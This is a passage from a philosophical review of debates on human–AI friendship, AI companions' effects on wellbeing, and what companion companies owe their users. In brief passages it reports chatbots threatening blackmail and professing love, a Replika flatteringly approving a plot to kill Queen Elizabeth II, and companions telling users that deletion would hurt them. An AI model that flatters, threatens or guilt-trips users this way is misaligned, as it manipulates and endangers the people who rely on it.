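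Most of this is testimony from people committed enough to review the app or join a group about it, and they used much cruder chatbots than today's. More people may well feel befriended now that chatbots converse better. Users' reports are good evidence about their side of the relationship, but can't show that the chatbot means them well.

### Inequality, programming and displacement

In *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good* (2025), a chapter for an Oxford University Press collection, Munn and Weijers answer much the same objections as in their 2023 paper. One is that humans and AI are too unequal to be friends. In the 2023 paper, they reply that people with severe intellectual disabilities have real friendships with people without intellectual disabilities, and that dogs can be friends too. They add that AI may soon be at least our equal in knowledge and in understanding emotions.

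Another objection is that AI lacks empathy, emotions and values. Munn and Weijers answer that positive intentions are what matter and that programmers can supply them. They even suggest that we could be surer of an AI's intentions than of a human's, since we can't look inside other people's minds. This overestimates how much control programmers have. Developers train today's chatbots on vast amounts of text and then adjust them, and the results can surprise even the developers. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, mention chatbots that have professed love and threatened blackmail.

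Some readers will feel that programmed affection doesn't count, just as it wouldn't count from someone who had been ordered to be your friend and couldn't disobey. In the 2022 chapter, Weijers and Munn reply that genes and upbringing have programmed us too. We didn't choose to prefer smiles to frowns, or to like the kinds of people we like. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks affection must be free of outside causes, but it doesn't remove the worry that a company chose the chatbot's preferences for its own purposes and can change them overnight.

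Munn and Weijers are more cautious about whether AI will displace human friends. In 2021 they wrote that it wouldn't matter if online friendships took time away from in-person ones, because online friendships are no worse. But they value AI friendships only to the extent that they are rewarding and don't replace or deter more valuable relationships. They also point out that human friendships can cause dependence and anxiety, and that a housebound or very shy person may have few human friends to displace. Defining friendship can't settle how often displacement happens, because that depends on how AI companions affect their users' lives.

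### Can you care about a chatbot for its own sake?

Critics usually object that a chatbot can't care about you. Lott and Hasselberger agree, and also argue that you can't sensibly care about a chatbot the way a friend would, because friends care about each other's good for its own sake and a chatbot has no good of its own.

Lott and Hasselberger explain this by likening a chatbot to a car and contrasting both with a camel. An oil change is good for a car, and cyanide is bad for a camel. But what counts as good condition in a car depends on what people want cars for, while a camel's health doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. You can therefore want a camel to thrive for its own sake. A collector who pampers an old car cares about its beauty or history, and someone who claimed to do it purely for the car's sake would puzzle us.

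A Replika user might object that they love the character, not the software. Lott and Hasselberger respond with an imaginary chatbot called Lamentbot, which plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. When the software works well, the character is miserable, so the good of the software differs from the good of the character. But Lamentbot's designers also made the character for a purpose, so Lott and Hasselberger think the character is as much a tool as the software.

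Lott and Hasselberger direct this argument at other defenders of robot friendship, such as Kate Darling and Nancy Jecker, but it applies equally to Weijers and Munn, who think people can value rivers, ecosystems and even a lovingly restored car for their own sakes. Weijers and Munn could say that their account only requires users to wish the AI well, and many users clearly do. Lott and Hasselberger would answer that these users either misunderstand what a chatbot is or don't care about it as a friend would. The two sides then disagree about whether a friendship can be based on such a large misunderstanding. Weijers and Munn allow friends to be wrong about each other, as long as this doesn't lead to bad intentions or bad interactions.

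The objection is especially awkward for Weijers because he is sympathetic to hedonism. If only pleasure is good for anyone, then nothing is good for a being that feels nothing, and its friends cannot wish it anything good. In the conference talk *Captive friends*, Weijers (2025) suggests that things can be good for an AI even without pleasure, as when a software upgrade helps it to function or develop, but an oil change is good for a car in much the same sense.

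Lott and Hasselberger's test has a weakness, because an artefact that could suffer would surely have a good of its own, whatever its makers built it for. But Lott and Hasselberger limit their conclusion to existing AI, and if existing chatbots feel nothing, Weijers and Munn don't yet have a full answer to it.

Prvulovich argues that the inclusive account counts too many relationships as friendships. A nurse can care about a patient who returns the goodwill and enjoys the visits, without the two being friends. Weijers and Munn could call this a weak friendship. But on their account friendships grow stronger as rewarding interactions accumulate, so a long-stay patient and a kind nurse would become close friends. Prvulovich adds that we value a friend's goodwill partly because the friend has singled us out. The colleagues who wish all of humanity well have not singled anyone out, yet Weijers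 and Munn accept their goodwill as a positive intention. A chatbot built to wish every subscriber well would also meet that condition.

### The profit motive

Klingsheim's *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* (2025), runner-up for the same Oxford prize, argues that companies will design AI to "hook" people at the expense of their other relationships. She compares such an AI to a possessive person who tries to cut you off from everyone else and is at best a bad friend. Munn and Weijers noted in 2021 that many people are wary of chatbots' commercial origins for similar reasons.

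A company's wish for profit doesn't by itself prevent a chatbot from meeting the positive-intention condition, because the company isn't a party to the friendship. The company might also make its money by selling something good for people. On the inclusive account, the condition depends on which goals direct the chatbot's behaviour. If its developers trained it to keep users talking, then that is its goal in the functional sense, and it promotes their welfare only when doing so keeps them talking. Lott and Hasselberger describe a similar case, a vet who treats animals well for the money and would harm them if that paid better.

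Training a chatbot on users' ratings doesn't solve the problem, since people often rate flattery highly. Weijers and Munn's example of a good machine is a robot that helps raise a child and does what is best for the child, even if the child asks for something else. By that standard, some AI companions might qualify as friends and others might be closer to the con artist. Users can't easily tell which kind they have, because that depends on how the company trained it.

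### Captive friends

Klingsheim also argues that if AI ever does become capable of real care, anyone who bought or sold such an AI would be trading in slaves, and that a slave and an owner can have at best a badly compromised friendship. In his December 2025 talk *Captive friends*, Weijers discussed the related worry that most AI companions cannot end the relationship with their user, when a friend should be free to leave.

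Weijers denies that this rules out friendship. In Jean-Paul Sartre's play *No Exit*, the characters must stay in one room together forever. Weijers argues that people in that position would still be friends if they wished each other well and mostly enjoyed each other's company. He suspects that critics often confuse relationships that aren't friendships with friendships that have bad consequences.

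The example shows that people can be friends even if they can't get away from each other. But Sartre's characters can still dislike one another and refuse to speak. An AI companion that must stay friendly whatever its user does lacks those freedoms as well as the ability to leave. To defend that kind of friendship, Weijers has to rely on his reply about programming, that our own affections aren't freely chosen either.

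He does think that an AI's inability to leave can do harm. It can allow and even encourage users to be abusive, which makes them worse people and may spoil their relationships with others. The abuse also damages the friendship, and perhaps the AI's development. The company behind the AI probably loses nothing, since it keeps the customer if the companion can't leave. In a good friendship, being unable to leave makes no difference, because neither party has a reason to leave. It can even protect a vulnerable person who says something terrible on a bad day and would suffer if their companion disappeared.

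Weijers proposes that policy should require AI companions to be able to end a relationship, particularly when a user is abusive or turns out to be too young for the service. The AI should first try to improve the user's behaviour and deal with its causes, and it can give warnings before it leaves. The user would lose only that companion and could start again with a new one, so the company would keep its customer. This penalty might be too light for someone who has had a companion for a week, but someone who has spent years with the same one would have much more to lose.

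## Whether AI companions do people good, and what companies owe their users

Even if people can be friends with a chatbot, the friendship may not be good for them. Weijers is sympathetic to hedonism, which gives him one reason to think it can be good. In August 2024 he gave a talk at the Australian National University called "False pleasures are intrinsically prudentially valuable and can save lives". He claimed in the subtitle that a chatbot's illusory but reliable caring can be better than a human friend's heartfelt but unreliable caring.

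### False pleasures

A false pleasure rests on a mistake, like the happiness of someone whose partner only pretends to love them. To an internalist hedonist, who looks only at how a pleasure feels, the mistake doesn't matter. On this view, comfort from a chatbot that feels nothing is worth as much to you as equally strong comfort from a friend. The chatbot might even provide more comfort over a year, because it answers at any hour, including when your friend is asleep.

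Weijers can call this caring illusory and still credit chatbots with positive intentions, because on his account of friendship those don't require feelings.

Weijers had defended false pleasures as a graduate student, in a 2007 talk, "Pleasure is the Only Thing of Value". The 2024 title makes a weaker claim, that false pleasures have some value in themselves, and many non-hedonists could agree. They would be more likely to reject the comparison with human friends. Philosophers writing for the South African website Stuff accept that AI can reduce loneliness, but argue that it lacks the understanding, emotions and moral responsibility that people need from each other to flourish. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that AI companions promise intimacy but rule out a genuinely reciprocal relationship. On views like these, a chatbot lacks what matters most in friendship,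 and offering more comfort doesn't make up for that.

Weijers claims only that the chatbot's caring *can* be better. On almost any theory of wellbeing, a chatbot that gets someone thinking of suicide through the night is better than a friend who doesn't pick up the phone. The claim is harder to defend for an ordinary user over many years, because it then depends partly on whether the chatbot leads users towards or away from other people.

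### Thirty students

The best-known evidence that chatbots can save lives is a Stanford University survey of about a thousand lonely students who used Replika. Weijers and Munn report in *AI companions can relieve loneliness* (2024) that 30 of the students said the chatbot had deterred them from suicide. The Stanford researchers had not asked specifically about suicide, so others may have had the same experience.

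Thirty people's accounts of why they are alive should be taken seriously. But the survey had no comparison group of similar students who didn't use Replika, so it can't show how many of the thirty would have found help elsewhere, or whether the app made other students worse off. Students who had a bad experience and deleted the app would also mostly be missing from a survey of users.

Evidence from the worst cases has the same limitation. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of intensive conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. The resulting lawsuit alleges that the app's design encouraged emotional dependence. Cases like these show that a companion can matter when someone's life is at risk, but not whether companions prevent more deaths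 than they cause.

### Four warning signs

In an article for The Conversation, Weijers and Munn list four "red flags" for AI companions. They write that the more of these a companion raises, the more likely it is to be bad for its user.

The first is unconditional approval, which Replika's chief executive and many users call the app's main advantage over human friends. But a friend who is always on your side will also support you when you are dangerously wrong. Jaswant Singh Chail's Replika encouraged his plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II, calling the plan "very wise". He broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow and was sentenced to nine years.

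Constant praise might do slower damage. Weijers and Munn cite a Dutch study of 120 pairs of parents and children, in which excessive praise from parents predicted lower self-esteem in their children, and more narcissism in children whose self-esteem was high. A chatbot praising an adult is very different from a parent praising a child, and Weijers and Munn acknowledge that they are assuming a similar effect. Leuenberger, in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, describes a more direct mechanism. People judge themselves by how others react to them, so you might think you are funny because people laugh at your jokes. A companion that laughed at all of them would give you a false picture of yourself.

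The second red flag is abuse without consequences. Developers could program companions to guide users towards better behaviour, but according to Weijers and Munn, they haven't. People who spend most of their time with a companion that exists to meet their needs may become more selfish and less empathetic. Robert Mahari, a Stanford researcher who has analysed ChatGPT logs, similarly says in Mashable's *Everything you need to know about AI companions* (2025) that people can now have "a relationship that consists only of receiving". If a companion objects to abuse but is always there the next day, users may come to believe that people who say no don't mean it. To address this problem, Weijers later proposed that companions be able to leave.

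The article cites no evidence that companions have made anyone more abusive. Weijers and Munn say in *Technology and Consumer Psychological Wellbeing* (2024) that there is little reason to link video games to gun violence. They need to explain why abusing a companion would affect how people behave elsewhere if shooting a character in a game does not. One possible answer is that players know they are playing, while many Replika users think of their companion as a friend and may be practising how to treat friends.

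The third is sexual content. Sex with another person takes effort and risks rejection, while a chatbot offers an easy substitute. Weijers and Munn worry that users who get used to the substitute will avoid sex with people. They cite how upset users were when Replika temporarily removed erotic role-play, but this shows only that people valued it, not that it put them off human partners. For some users, it might serve as practice and make them more likely to seek a human partner.

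The last red flag is corporate ownership. Companies may present themselves as caring about their users, but they need to make a profit, and they can change or shut down a companion whenever they choose. This warning has the strongest evidence because companies have already done both.

### A change of tone

The article is much less favourable to AI companions than the paper Munn and Weijers gave at a conference in 2023. In that paper, they concluded that nobody has a moral responsibility to discourage friendships with AI, and that the risks are not unique to such friendships. The benefits they listed included that shy or awkward people could practise their social skills on a chatbot, and that people with severe disfigurements could have a friend without prejudice about their looks. They also mentioned early research on designing a chatbot for survivors of sexual violence, who may find a chatbot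 less intimidating to talk to than a person.

The two pieces mostly answer different questions. In 2023 Munn and Weijers asked whether befriending an AI is wrong in principle, while allowing that there might be practical worries. In 2024 they were advising people about products already on sale. But their emphasis did change on unconditional support, which they listed as an advantage of chatbots in 2023 and as a danger a year later. Corporate ownership is also a problem for their earlier claim that the risks are not unique. Human friends can change or leave too, but a company can alter thousands of people's AI friends overnight.

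In their 2022 chapter *Rejecting the appropriate sentimentality criterion*, Weijers and Munn suggested that governments might have to regulate chatbots like dangerous activities or unhealthy substances if relationships with AI are much worse than human friendships and take time away from them. If the relationships are valuable, the companies may instead owe their users extra care.

### What studies of users have found

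In *AI companions*, a chapter in a Routledge book on digital wellbeing, Weijers and Munn (2026) use philosophical theory and empirical research to assess how AI companions are likely to affect wellbeing. They start from the importance of friendship to a good life. Because loneliness is rising and many chatbots are free, they think a billion people may soon consider an AI their friend. At that scale, even a small average effect on wellbeing would matter a great deal.

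For *The Rise of AI Companions*, one of the larger studies, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, 244 of whom also donated their chats, which contained 413,509 messages. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship, and people who used them for companionship had lower wellbeing. The link was strongest among people who used the chatbots intensively, told them more about themselves and had little support from other people.

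These findings don't prove that the chatbots made anyone unhappy. People who see a doctor often are less healthy than people who don't, but not because of the doctor. Unhappiness and isolation may likewise lead people to chatbots, and the most unhappy may use them most. Still, Munn and Weijers expected people without much human support to benefit most, so the findings count against their more optimistic claims. If companions do help such people, the help wasn't enough to bring their wellbeing up to that of other users.

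Other evidence is more encouraging, though it concerns different groups. According to Brookings' *Should you have an AI companion?* (2025), some research has found improvements in older users' mental health or wellbeing. In their consumer chapter, Weijers and Munn cite a randomised trial by Stephanie Greer and colleagues (2019), in which young people who had recently finished cancer treatment did better with a chatbot than a control group did. Random assignment avoids the problem of unhappy people choosing chatbots. But this was a feasibility trial, a first test of whether a larger trial is worth running, and the chatbot taught exercises from positive psychology, which made it closer to a counsellor than to a friend. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of using Replika every night for years.

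*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By that standard, Replika could have kept a lonely student alive and still harmed them by encouraging unnecessary dependence. The paper presents most of its claims about harm as hypotheses, some of which randomised trials could test. A trial that compared an ordinary companion with both a less flattering one and no companion would test Weijers and Munn's warnings much better than another survey of users.

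### Predictions about AI friends

Weijers and Munn's case for AI friendship also relies on predictions. In 2021 they thought it was not a great stretch to imagine that AI best friends would soon be common. In 2023 they went further, calling it possible, or even likely, that AI would soon be a less risky friend than most humans. Both predictions deserve some of the scepticism in Weijers's book *How to Think about Progress: A Skeptic's Guide to Technological Progress*.

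The first has held up fairly well. Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in 2025, and Knox and colleagues cite an estimate that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month, though using a companion is not the same as having a best friend. The second is more doubtful because it depends on what companies choose to build. A chatbot can get much better at conversation while staying just as flattering, and flattery may be what keeps people subscribed.

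### What companies owe their users

*Corporate responsibility for the termination of digital friends*, which appeared online in January 2022, begins with the point that it is illegal to kill your best friend, or in many places your pet, but a company may legally delete your digital friend whenever it likes. Munn and Weijers argue that companies should protect users from the effects of such deletions, and their argument doesn't depend on their theory of friendship. They say that anyone who reads what Replika users write has to admit that many of them depend on it emotionally, whether or not it is really their friend. Losing it would distress people who have no good human friends. Some people who think of it as their best friend might grieve as they would for a person, and even consider suicide. Munn and Weijers conclude that companies that plan to profit from these attachments should take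 responsibility for them.

This claim is harder to reject than the claim that chatbots are friends, because it requires only that people can get hurt and that the company can foresee it.

Their main example is from late 2020, when Replika's owner put some features behind a paywall and many users found that their companion would no longer hug them. The hugs were only words between asterisks, which the companion typed when a user was upset, but people in the Replika Friends group had found them comforting and missed them. The company said it hadn't meant to remove them. Users would presumably mind losing the whole companion far more.

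Munn and Weijers want companies to do four things:

- state clearly the risks of using the service as a friend
- tell users promptly about interruptions and what updates might change
- give reasonable warning before a major change or a shutdown
- direct users to grief support.

They would prefer companies to do this voluntarily, but doubt that all of them will. Game companies have shut down online worlds that players loved, with little thought for the players. Munn and Weijers suggest a law on "service stewardship" for companions, modelled on product stewardship, under which manufacturers are responsible for a product's environmental costs over its whole life, including disposal.

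In the 2024 consumer chapter, Weijers and Munn add that a company closing a companion service should preferably give users a way to keep their companions. It could leave the old servers running, let users move their data to another provider, or publish the code so that users can run the companion themselves.

### Changes and shutdowns since 2023

In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, and users described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". The company said sexual content had never been the purpose of the app. Weijers and Munn think the real reason was legal threats in Italy. The company later reversed the change, but by then users knew how easily it could alter their companions.

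Forever Voices, another companion company, shut down without notice after police arrested its founder for setting fire to his own apartment. When the companion app Soulmate closed later in 2023, some users held digital funerals.

Munn and Weijers's proposals would have helped in some of these cases more than others. A warning would have given Replika users time to prepare, but their companions would still have changed. Forever Voices could not have warned its users, so they could have kept their companions only if the company had arranged it in advance. Moving a companion to a new provider would also mean handing over years of intimate conversation, and critics already have privacy concerns about these apps.

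Keeping a companion available may not always be kind, either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied how people in five Reddit communities write about losing AI companions. In a random sample of 500 posts, 50 were about a companion changing or ending. Users who saw their companion as more human tended to grieve more intensely. Those who believed a change could be undone often got stuck trying to fix it. Users who had ended the relationship themselves seemed more at peace. People who are coping well have less reason to post, so the study can't show how common such grief is. But it suggests that a half-working copy kept on an old server to prevent grief could prolong it instead.

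Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend designing a proper ending instead. One of their prototypes is a companion in the form of a cloud, and users know from the start that its life is limited. They report that no major companion company has deliberately designed any ending.

Some users also find it hard to leave their AI companions. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the chatbot if they could no longer talk to it. Others have felt guilty about deleting theirs, and some companions have made this worse by saying that deletion would hurt them. Weijers has the opposite worry, that the AI can't leave its user. Knox and colleagues suggest borrowing an idea from the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s. Some Tamagotchis died if neglected, which upset children, but others grew up, found a partner and moved away.

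Munn and Weijers see the same problem of corporate power in metaverses, shared virtual worlds where people can meet, play and work. In *The real ethical problem with metaverses* (2023), they argue that the real problem is commercial, because a company can lock users into its own system and then close it for reasons unrelated to them. Other critics fear that virtual experiences are impoverished and make people worse at dealing with each other offline. Weijers and Munn had given a talk on AI friends in 2022 with almost the same title as the paper. In both, they criticise the technology's owners and reject the idea that the technology is bad in itself.

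So far, lawmakers have paid more attention to what AI companions say than to what happens when they are shut down. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires companies to make clear that a companion is an AI where users might be misled, to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and to give minors extra protection. It does not require companies to warn users before changing or closing a companion, or to offer grief support.

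Safety measures can also end these relationships. After the fourteen-year-old's death, Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, but some users described it as "absolute hell". The duties Munn and Weijers propose would rightly have allowed the ban, but would have required the company to warn those teenagers and tell them where to find help.
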